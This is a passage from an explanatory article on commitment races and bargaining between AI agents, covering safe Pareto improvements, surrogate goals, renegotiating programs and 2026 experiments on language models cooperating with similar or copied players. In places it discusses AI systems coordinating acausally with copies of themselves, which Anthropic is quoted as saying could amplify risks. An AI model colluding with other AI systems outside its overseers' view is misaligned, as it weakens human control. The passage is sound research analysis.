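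This would prevent some mistakes. In the earlier problem, where Ben can get at most 100 − 0.3x if Ann gets x, the Nash solution gives Ann 100 and Ben 70. Suppose Ann commits to demanding 100, and they later discover that Ben can get at most 100 − x. Her demand would leave him with nothing, while the Nash solution would now give them 50 each.

But if Ben has committed to a different bargaining solution, he and Ann may learn from a shared model only that their demands clash. They might also disagree about how to build the model, since Ben does better under one in which a failed deal barely hurts him. Ann also still needs a policy for bargainers who have made no such commitment. If she gives way to anyone who has simply committed to Dare, Ben gains by committing to Dare instead. So agents can still race to make other commitments alongside this one.

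The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, considers a simpler condition in its April 2026 agenda. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until later. Each could add a clause that drops its demand if the other's turns out to be incompatible. But a rival that knew about the clause could safely demand more, so each system may prefer to leave it out. In Chicken, the clause would put Ann in the same position as the driver with the laser scanner.

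### Revising a policy when new possibilities appear

An agent that commits early may also have failed to think of some possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility. A "closed-minded" agent keeps its original plan, while an "open-minded" agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of the possibility, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior.

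Their example is a game of Chicken, described here with Ann and Ben's payoffs. Ann assumes that Ben will predict her policy and adapt to it, so she plans to Dare whatever he does. Then she sees him Dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers Dare no matter what anyone else's policy is. Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have given to meeting such a driver. With that probability, always Daring was worth 5 − 14c, the same as throwing out the steering wheel, and giving way was worth 1. She therefore sticks to her plan if c is below 2/7.

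Ann is still updateless, because c is the probability from before she saw Ben Dare. If c is 10%, she Dares even though she can tell that Ben is one of the stubborn drivers, since he would have Swerved if he had predicted her policy and adapted to it. They crash. If she instead thinks she should have treated the two kinds of driver as equally likely, c is 50% and she Swerves.

If Ben isn't stubborn, he can take advantage of this. If he foresees that Daring will make Ann think of stubborn drivers, and that she will then set c at 50%, he Dares and gets 5. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They describe a version of open-mindedness in which an agent doesn't revise its policy if doing so would let someone exploit it. But Ann would then always Dare, even when c is 50% and she thinks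 the policy was worth −2. They prefer the version that others can sometimes exploit.

That seems reasonable for Ann, but it doesn't stop the race. If strange behaviour can make her take new possibilities seriously, others have a reason to commit to strange behaviour early. She would be safer if she based c on the processes that produce bargainers, such as evolution, and gave little weight to what Ben happens to do. Macé and colleagues mention this approach but leave open how an agent should set its priors.

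They also set aside uncertainty about logic, which matters most when agents learn about each other by reasoning. If Ann works out that Ben will Dare, it's unclear whether she has thought of a new possibility, which should change her prior, or learned a fact, which should not. An open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded because others could find a fixed policy easier to simulate.

### Commitments that take time to bind

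Another proposal gives agents a chance to withdraw their commitments. They register each commitment with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when it arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period.

Suppose the waiting period is one minute. Ann registers a commitment to Dare, and Ben, who hasn't seen it yet, registers the same commitment a second later. Without a waiting period, they would crash. Under the protocol, each must submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment before their own minute is up. The system reveals each decision only after that driver's deadline. Because Ben registered later, only he may make his decision depend on the other driver's. He submits "withdraw if Ann keeps hers". Ann keeps hers, so Ben Swerves, and she gets 5 while he gets 1.

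The decisions have to stay secret because otherwise Ann and Ben would race to announce that they would not withdraw. To discourage leaks, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. It also lets Ann make her decision depend on a later offer from Ben. This could help them find a deal that both prefer to the one they rushed into, though Chicken has no such deal because the payoffs of 5 and 1 already add up to the maximum of 6.

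Speed still determines who gets the payoff of 5. Ben might also Dare despite coming second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents could commit outside the system, unless the system was much cheaper or more credible than the alternatives. They could also get around its secrecy by announcing a decision and paying a trusted third party to submit it for them. Agents who never communicate have no shared register.

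### Putting off thought about rivals

Ann could also avoid thinking about her rivals until she has found better principles for dealing with them. Until then, she can't discover a commitment that she would feel forced to adapt to.

As with the blindfold, Ben can still predict how she will eventually respond to him. Her protection therefore comes from the principle she will adopt. The delay only makes it less likely that something she learns about Ben will push her towards a worse principle.

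It may be hard to find good principles for dealing with rivals without thinking about rivals. Ann could study bargaining in general terms, but she might then work out what a typical rival would do, which is close to working out what Ben will do. She also gives up any deals she could have made while she waits, and she may not have time to finish if the cars are already moving.

### Safe Pareto improvements

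Agents could also keep their demands and make a clash less harmful. Safe Pareto improvements aim to do this, leaving no player worse off however the original game would have gone. For example, two sides about to fight over territory could agree to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a precise definition. Start by removing every action that is "strictly dominated", meaning that some other action is better for the player whatever the others do, and repeat until no such actions remain. A new game is then a safe Pareto improvement on the old one if it meets two conditions:

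1. The two games have the same structure. Their actions match up one to one, and each player's payoffs in the new game are mu + b, where u is the old payoff, m is a positive number and b is a constant. (Different players can have different values of m and b.)
2. No outcome is worse for any player than the matching outcome of the old game, and at least one is better for somebody.

Their main example adds a third action to Ben's side of Chicken:

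| | Ben Swerves | Ben Dares | Ben Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann Swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 8, 0 |
| **Ann Dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 | 8, 0 |

Ben never Concedes, because he gets 0 if he does and at least 1 if he Swerves. The extra action therefore shouldn't affect how they play. But if he did Concede, the drivers would get 8 in total, more than they can get any other way.

To make use of this, Ann and Ben agree to play a "token game". Each privately writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect on their own, but the drivers have committed to act on them as follows:

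| Ann writes | Ben writes | What they then do | New payoffs | Original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Swerve | Ben Concedes and Ann pays him 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | Dare | Ben Concedes and Ann pays him 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Ben Concedes and Ann pays him 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dare | Dare | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both Swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

In the first three rows, Ann Dares and Ben Concedes, so Ann gets 8 and then pays Ben part of it. In the last row, the lottery gives each driver an average of −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2.

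Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the token game has the same structure as Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver still writes "Dare" with probability 1/6, but their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

Removing the crash altogether would make writing "Dare" harmless, so the drivers would have less reason to write "Swerve". The token game keeps the penalty for clashing in proportion to the other payoffs. If both drivers' payoffs change in the same way, they can't be scaled down by more than half, because there is only 8 to share and a driver who Dares alone would get less than 5.

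### Why the players don't have to agree about the original game

Suppose Ann and Ben could instead agree to toss a coin to decide who Dares and who Swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. If both are confident of getting 5 in the original game, neither will accept the coin toss. They can't both be right, but each has a reason to exaggerate their confidence, so talking may not help.

The token game avoids this disagreement. If Ann expects to Dare while Ben Swerves, she should expect the same thing to happen on paper, where she still gets 5. If she is wrong and they both Dare, she gets −2 instead of −9. Ben can reason the same way from the opposite expectation. Neither has to persuade the other, or even assign probabilities to the outcomes.

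They do have to believe that they will play the two games in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call this kind of belief an "outcome correspondence". They think that predicting which equilibrium players will choose is probably an unsolvable problem, but that it's often easier to say how the outcomes of two games are related. In this example, we need to assume that removing a strictly dominated action makes no difference and that people play games with the same structure in the same way.

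Both assumptions seem plausible for agents who care only about payoffs. They are less plausible if focal points matter as much as Schelling thought, since a custom about who gives way on the road might not carry over to words on paper. Even the action Ben would never choose could single him out as the driver who ought to give way.

The drivers also need to enforce their agreement. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), points out that anyone can check afterwards whether the players of a token game did what they promised, so a court could enforce those promises. Earlier schemes had the players send delegates with altered goals, which are much harder to verify.

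### Ordinary Chicken

Without the extra action, payments can't produce a safe Pareto improvement in Chicken. The drivers already get the maximum total of 6 in every outcome without a crash, so raising one driver's payoff in any of those outcomes would lower the other's. Ann's payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 must therefore stay the same. This requires m to be 1 and b to be 0, so a crash must still give her −9.

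If Ann got 6 for Daring alone, only that outcome would have the maximum total, now 7. Her payoffs could then improve from −9, 1, 3 and 6 to −6, 2, 3.6 and 6 without changing Ben's.

Another solution from Sauerberg and Oesterheld for the ordinary game involves an outsider. Ann and Ben agree that they will both Swerve whatever they write, and then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff their written moves would have given in the original game. If both write "Dare", each must end up with −9, so together they pay 24 to whoever holds a certificate that they sold beforehand. A buyer who expects each driver to write "Dare" with probability 1/6 should value the certificate at 24/36, or 2/3. If the drivers share this price equally, each averages 3 instead of 2.67, and nobody crashes.

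This works only if selling the certificate doesn't affect what the drivers write. They must not try to raise the price by committing to Daring before the sale, and they must not see the price until they have played, because it might reveal what the buyer expects them to do. The buyer is making an ordinary bet and could lose money. Two separate pairs of drivers could swap certificates instead of using a buyer.

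### Programs that renegotiate

A token game requires a joint agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues study improvements that players can adopt separately in program games. Each player starts with a default program, perhaps one that always Dares, and builds it into a program that can renegotiate:

1. If the other program can't renegotiate, use the default.
2. If it can, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
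3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

Each player chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given their own beliefs. The players need not have accurate beliefs about each other or be in a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if the players are certain nobody will punish a program for being able to renegotiate, each does at least as well by adding this ability to whatever program they would otherwise have chosen. The ability changes the outcome only if both programs propose the same improvement, in which case both players do at least as well as before.

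The programs still have to propose the same improvement, which could be as hard as agreeing in the first place. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program list every outcome it would accept. If the lists overlap, the programs use a shared rule to choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no alternative is better for one player without being worse for another. The players have to coordinate on the shared rule, as they would on a programming language, but they have no conflict over it.

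Suppose Ann's and Ben's defaults would both Dare. Ann's program could accept any outcome that gives Ben exactly 1 and her at least 1, and Ben's could do the same with the roles reversed. Both programs would then accept the outcome that gives each person 1, so Ann and Ben can settle on it without deciding who deserves more. They don't need a shared coin, since each gets 1 on average if both independently Dare about 41% of the time.

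Ann's offer gives Ben no more than he would have got by giving way, so it shouldn't encourage him to hold out. Her program's list can also depend on his. If he would have accepted 1 while she got 5, she can leave out the outcome that gives them 1 each.

In general, the theorem guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome, which in Chicken is 1. It also assumes that Ben won't respond to Ann's additional offers by withdrawing outcomes he would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be higher, because players can always have beliefs that lead them to settle for exactly this much.

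### When a softer crash makes drivers bolder

Giving two drivers 1 each instead of −9 when they would otherwise crash is a safe improvement for any fixed pair of default programs, but it can lead the players to choose worse defaults. Suppose Ann and Ben know from the start that every clash will give them 1 each. Ann then loses nothing by Daring. If Ben Dares, she gets 1 whether she Dares or Swerves, and if he Swerves, she gets 5 by Daring instead of 3. The same is true for Ben. If both therefore always Dare, each gets 1, less than the 2.67 they would average in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken.

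DiGiovanni acknowledges in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda that the published program offers the fallback too freely. The proposed remedy is for Ann to offer the fallback only if Ben doesn't bargain harder against agents who offer it, so he would lose it by becoming more aggressive. This condition seems easy to add, but nobody has yet checked the formal details.

Ben may also want assurances about Ann's demands before he takes part. The agenda describes two conditions he might impose:

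- **Participation independence:** Ann demands the same amount as she would if Ben didn't take part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** Ann demands the same amount as she would if she had known in advance that Ben wouldn't take part.

Suppose Ann demands 60% whether or not Ben takes part, but only because she expects him to. If she had known he wouldn't, she would have demanded 50%. She meets the first condition but not the second. Given the assumptions about beliefs, the first is enough for the theorem. Some researchers think the second matters too, because without it, expecting a fallback could raise demands and make conflict more likely with those who refuse the fallback.

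### Agents who can't sign anything together

Agents who never communicate can't exchange pieces of paper or pay each other, so they can't play most token games. A renegotiating policy looks more promising, because Ann and Ben can each adopt one separately and only need to recognise each other's.

Recognition may be difficult, because Ann has to know both what Ben will demand and what he would have demanded if her own policy had been different. In a program game, she could find out by running his program against other programs. An agent with only a rough model of Ben might predict his action correctly and still be wrong about what he would have demanded under a different policy.

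Some mistakes would do little harm. Suppose Ben always Dares and does not intend to renegotiate, but Ann wrongly thinks he will. She Dares 41% of the time, as the fallback requires. Ben then averages about −0.7, less than the 1 he could have got by Swerving against her default. So he gains nothing by pretending, although he loses less by being stubborn than he would if Ann had judged him correctly.

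The older idea of a "surrogate goal" requires even less cooperation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. Suppose Ben might threaten to destroy something Ann values. She builds a successor that still wants to protect it, but wants very slightly more to prevent something that doesn't matter to her, such as anyone drawing a particular pattern. Ben then does slightly better by threatening to draw the pattern. The successor gives in about as often as before, so he has almost no reason to change his demands. But if it refuses and he carries out the threat, he draws the pattern and leaves the thing Ann values unharmed.

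Ann doesn't have to change her goals to do this, as long as she responds to threats against the pattern as she would to equally credible threats against what she values. If she gives in to them less often, Ben will go back to his original threat, and if she gives in more often, she invites more threats.

Ann can adopt a surrogate goal alone, and Ben only has to predict it, so the idea fits acausal bargaining better than a token game does. It helps less in Chicken, because Ben's only threat is to stay on the road, and he can't redirect the crash toward the surrogate goal. Improvements that one player can make alone may also be hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that the search is NP-hard for one class of them, in which a player commits to act on some function of what they would have done by default, so probably no method is fast in every case.

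### Choosing among improvements

In the version of Chicken where Ben can Concede, the drivers could use the extra 2 in many ways. Ann prefers a token game that adds 2 to all her payoffs and leaves Ben's unchanged, while Ben prefers the reverse. Both token games are safe Pareto improvements, but if each driver insists on their favourite, they end up playing the original game.

So the race can start again, with each agent trying to commit first to the improvement it prefers. Less is at stake than before, because if the drivers fail to agree, they are no worse off than if nobody had thought of the idea. But without agreement they lose its protection and may still crash.

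Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how common this problem is by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size, with three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced larger improvements than earlier methods, and produced them substantially more often. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to choose an improvement, since a payment lets one player gain at the other's expense. The lists of acceptable outcomes in DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs limit what the players can lose in this dispute, but they don't settle who gets the remaining gains.

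### How early commitments could rule out improvements

Suppose Ann has already thrown out her steering wheel when Ben suggests a token game. Some of its outcomes require her to Swerve, which she can no longer do. She could have accepted if she had instead committed to Dare unless both of them adopted a safe Pareto improvement. This exception needn't reward Ben for Daring, provided the improvement preserves the original incentives, whereas a clause that dropped her demand whenever there was a clash would.

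The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort. But it worries that AI systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake, which it calls "lock-out". For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by making an exception for surrogate goals when there is no human to ask.

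AI systems might also keep the ability to make an improvement but lose the incentive. Suppose an AI system fixes its demands first and adopts a surrogate goal later. Others might suspect that it demanded more because it expected that future threats would no longer hurt anything it cared about, and they might refuse to direct their threats at the surrogate. If so, AI systems need to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments, which is difficult when they are racing to commit.

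The theorem about renegotiation also assumes that players choose their programs independently, but agents in a race commit early to influence each other. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but it wants to check this more carefully. Agents may also base their demands on crude signs, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. Agents who refuse to use them might then demand more from those who do, which would make willingness to renegotiate a disadvantage.

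The agenda includes a checklist of risks for developers and tests of whether language models recommend commitments that rule out these improvements. The Center is cautious about training models to avoid such commitments, because the models might become reluctant to commit to anything and delay the commitments that would make a safe Pareto improvement possible.

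## What current AI systems do when the other player reasons like them

Researchers can test language models in games like these by describing the rules and asking for a move. In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues published results for nine models and five games. They told each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a similarity score

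In Kundu and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The instructions defined similarity as how similarly the two players reason about the same strategic problem. They also said that each player cared only about its own points and that the other player had the same information. An earlier version said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", but the researchers dropped it because models interpreted it in incompatible ways.

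When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models switched to cooperating when the similarity score was high enough: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. All six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

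These percentages are rough because each is based on ten answers. A model that cooperates a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of defecting ten times in a row. But the six models behaved consistently at neighbouring scores, so the overall pattern is probably real.

The models also wrote out their reasoning, and Kundu and colleagues had another model check it for 17 kinds of justification. Nearly all of the reasoning was about getting the most points for the model itself, and concern for the players' joint total was rare. Arguments from superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the models cooperated because they expected to get more points that way.

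Most models that reacted to the score treated it as the probability s that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise act independently. Cooperating then earns one point more than defecting if the other player matches the choice, and one point less if it acts independently. The expected gain from cooperating is s − (1 − s), which is positive when s is above 50%. A few answers assumed instead that a player who didn't match would do the opposite. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better only when s is above 75%. Because the scores went up in steps of ten, a model would switch to cooperating at 60% under the first reading and at 80% under the second. These are the two ends of the observed range.

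GPT 5.4 mini usually reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, that the other player will notice this too, and that both will therefore defect. It did so even at 100%. Claude Haiku sometimes calculated expected payoffs at 80% and cooperated, but at 100% it could conclude that an identical player would also see the case for defecting. If a player has already decided that defecting is rational, being told that the other player reasons exactly as it does can make it more confident that the other will defect.

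### How stable the behaviour is

Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, which is consistent with the calculation above. If mutual cooperation is worth 5 instead of 2, and a lone defector's payoff rises by the same amount, the threshold falls from 50% to 20%. With these payoffs, and with even larger benefits, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. GPT 5.4 mini still always defected. When Kundu and colleagues gave Gemini more room to reason, it switched more abruptly, close to the calculated threshold of 50%.

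Some models behaved differently when the instructions were reworded, even though the meaning was the same. In one test the instructions described the players as "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the scores, so that 20% different meant the same as 80% similar. Gemini and GPT barely changed, but Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected.

### The similarity equilibrium

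Kundu and colleagues also turned the models' reasoning into a formal definition. Suppose both players follow the same strategy s, and one of them considers switching to s′. A Nash equilibrium assumes that the other player stays with s. In a similarity equilibrium, the player expects the other to make the same switch with probability b, their similarity. The pair (s, s) is an equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

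u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s),

where u(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. The mixture bs′ + (1 − b)s means that the other player uses s′ with probability b and s otherwise.

When b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players choose whichever strategy is best if both follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium once b is above 1/2.

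Chicken is more complicated. Suppose Ann and Ben both Swerve, and Ann considers always Daring. She gains by this only if b is below 1/7, as in the earlier calculation about agents who reason alike. But she could also Dare with some small probability ε. Her expected gain is then

2ε(1 − b) − 12bε².

For a small enough ε, this is positive whenever b is below 1, because a crash requires both drivers to Dare, so its probability shrinks much faster than the gains do. Both drivers always Swerving is therefore an equilibrium only if they are perfectly similar. Kundu and colleagues make the same point with their own payoffs.

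To find what the drivers do instead, suppose both Dare with probability p and Ann considers changing hers to p′. Ben's probability becomes q = bp′ + (1 − b)p, and her expected payoff is 3 + 2p′ − 2q − 12p′q. She has no reason to change when

p = (1 − b) / (6(1 + b)).

| Similarity b | Each Dares with probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 2.96 |
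| 0.75 | 2.4% | 2.99 |
| 1 | 0% | 3 |

So even a modest similarity would prevent most crashes, if both drivers reasoned like this and agreed on b.

Some games have no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. An example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win gives 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. Similar players gain from matching each other, so they want to settle on a single move. But if both play rock, either player does better on average by switching to paper. Switching gives 2 if the other stays with rock and 1 if the other switches too, while staying gives 1.

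A bigger limitation for bargaining is that the definition covers only symmetric games in which both players follow the same strategy, so the outcome where Ann Dares and Ben Swerves can't be a similarity equilibrium. If Ben had a third action, or far less to lose in a crash, it would be unclear what "the same switch" means for him. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how language models behave. They don't claim that rational agents should follow it, and a causal decision theorist would reject it.

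### Chicken and larger groups

In the mixed equilibrium of the study's version of Chicken, each driver gives way 90% of the time, and most models gave way about that often when they had no similarity score. With a score, even a low one, they usually gave way every time. This is more cautious than the similarity equilibrium, in which each driver gives way about 92% of the time at a score of 10% and 97% at 50%. Claude Haiku was an exception, giving way 70% to 90% of the time at scores below 80%.

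Always giving way works well when both players do it, but it rewards anyone who commits to Dare.

A score of 0% had the opposite effect on two models. Gemini gave way only 70% of the time, and Gemma never did. They reasoned that a completely different driver wouldn't choose the same action, so going straight was safe. Two copies of Gemma that both received this score would therefore crash, because both would reason this way and go straight. Neither would have any way to find out that the score was wrong.

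Cooperation also fell when there were more players. In a public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute one point to a common pot, which then grows by half and is split equally among them. Gemini contributed at high rates once the score reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only when the score was 100%. Claude Haiku never contributed.

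Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models assigned a lower probability to everyone making the same choice. If each of the other two players matches a player's choice with probability 50%, both match it only 25% of the time. This may explain the behaviour but doesn't justify it. A player who contributes loses half a point after getting its own share back, and gains half a point from each other player who contributes, whatever the third player does. If each of the others matches its choice with probability b, its expected gain from contributing is b − 1/2, so the threshold is still 50%.

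The study also included a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator. Models mostly cooperated when they were given no score, and less often when given a low one.

### Scores based on nothing

In the experiments so far, the score came without an explanation. Kundu and colleagues then told the models that it came from comparing the players on a test, such as moral dilemmas, a hard academic exam or questions about Newcomb's problem, and encouraged them to consider how relevant the test was. The choice of test made little difference, but when a test was named, Claude Haiku kept cooperating at the highest scores, where it had previously stopped.

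In two versions of the experiment, the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are unrelated to how the players reason. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated this score as noise, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to it as they did to other scores. In the original experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the instructions said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. People can also be swayed by irrelevant similarities. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

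The models could correctly calculate what follows from a 70% chance of matching choices, but many of them didn't check whether the 70% figure measured that chance. This weakens the case that they were reasoning about correlation.

Similarity scores based on models' real answers can also mislead. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers on four tests and gave the models their similarity scores before they played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players averaged 1.73 points each when the scores came from moral questions. They averaged 1.02, barely above the 1 point from mutual defection, when the scores came from an academic exam, where the models' answers differed much more. The models were the same in both cases, so at least one of these tests gave scores that were a poor guide to how they would play.

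The models also judged their similarity directly after seeing each other's answers and reasoning, and they tended to rate it as high. On the academic exam, they rated each other as far more similar than their answers were, and average payoffs rose to 1.62.

However, a model that cooperates because of a high score can be exploited. GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five models, defects whatever the score. A model that cooperates with it because the two gave similar answers to moral questions gets nothing, while GPT 5.4 mini gets 3.

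### Attitudes to decision theory

Other researchers have asked models about decision theory instead of having them play games. Oesterheld and colleagues, cited by Kundu and colleagues, wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models lean further towards evidential decision theory. Anthropic reported the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. In a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic explains that it tested this because models with evidential leanings may be better at cooperating with copies of themselves without any interaction. That could help them reach good agreements with other agents, but it could also amplify some risks.

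The test can't easily distinguish evidential from functional decision theory, because both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a twin. thezvi suspects that the apparent trend towards evidential decision theory is a trend towards functional decision theory, and adds that Opus 4.7, when asked directly, answers that it doesn't favour evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky suggested checking whether models choose one box in Newcomb's problem but choose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which would point to functional decision theory.

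Cooper, who helped write the questions, reviewed the cases where Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer and found 17, excluding badly designed questions. In 13 of them, evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same thing, so following functional decision theory can't explain the model's answers. Only two of the 17 distinguished updating from being updateless. Another 16 departures came from questions that also measure something else. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will reason causally. Opus 4.7 said no, which counts as a causal answer, but it may just have thought a warning was unnecessary.

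The results are therefore little evidence about updatelessness, which matters greatly when agents can predict one another. They also cover only what a model endorses, and a model that endorses cooperating with a twin may not recognise when its opponent is a twin.

Developers don't run such tests every time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has no section on decision theory. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has one, but the July card for Claude Opus 5 doesn't. A more regular record would be useful because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. An agent that reflects on its decision theory may endorse the one it started with, so the leanings of early models could influence those of later ones.

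### From a score to a prediction

In acausal bargaining, nobody hands the agents a similarity score. They have to work out for themselves how the other will decide.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models' apparent special treatment of copies of themselves depended on whether they expected the other player's policy to match their own. They cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. This is what evidential reasoning would recommend, and it suggests that the models aren't responding to a shared name or developer.

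According to Kundu and colleagues, the models in Meulemans and colleagues (2026) infer how similar the other player is from a history of earlier interactions, instead of being given a score. This is more realistic, but agents who have never interacted would have no such history.

An outside observer can predict a model's behaviour to some extent. According to MATS, a research training programme, Cuhel and colleagues' method needs only 5 to 10 sample scenarios to forecast how a model will behave in new ones, and accounts for about half of the variation on average. This level of accuracy would still allow many mistakes, since Ann could profit from bluffing against a driver who sees through her only half the time.

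*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) argues that an inclination towards superrational reasoning isn't enough for different models to cooperate acausally. This inclination seems to help some recent models avoid defecting against identical copies. But a model that merely assumes others will reason as it does may be exploited by those that don't, and Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. To cooperate successfully, models would also need to be able to tell which others will reciprocate, and that may be quite an advanced skill.

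Models also change quickly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them played over several rounds. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over a few generations of OpenAI's small models, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An agent that had learned to predict one model could be badly wrong about its successor.

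### Bargaining and early commitment

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor proxy for bargaining, because two similar players in that game have one obvious outcome to aim for.

Affonso's results suggest that these are separate traits. The study included a demand game in which two players each name a share and get it only if the shares are compatible. Models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less than others. The models' average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, regardless of how often they cooperated.

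On these averages, clashes should be uncommon. Two models that each demand 51% would slightly exceed the total, while two that each demand 32% would leave more than a third of the money unclaimed. This is mildly reassuring about greed, but as with the €12 experiment on people, an equal split is easy to find when both players value the same money equally. The clash between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions arose because the players' options differed, and a game about splitting a fixed sum doesn't test that case.

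There is even less evidence on safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test language models on them but reports no results yet in its agenda. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the idea, even when given a lot of background material. They expect clear failures in only a small fraction of prompts about high-stakes bargaining, and they aren't sure how much they can learn about future models from today's.

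None of these experiments lets a model choose when to commit. In Kundu and colleagues' games, both players answer once, and neither gains anything by answering sooner. Varying how long Gemini could reason showed how thinking affects its answer, but its opponent couldn't see or exploit the change in reasoning time.

A test of commitment races would have to let a model either commit to an action early or keep thinking and risk its opponent committing first. The opponent would need to respond to predictions of what the model will do. The experimenters could then vary how likely the opponent is to give way. In Chicken, committing has the higher expected payoff when that probability is above 5/6, so they could see whether models commit above that threshold or hold back because the other player may be making the same calculation.
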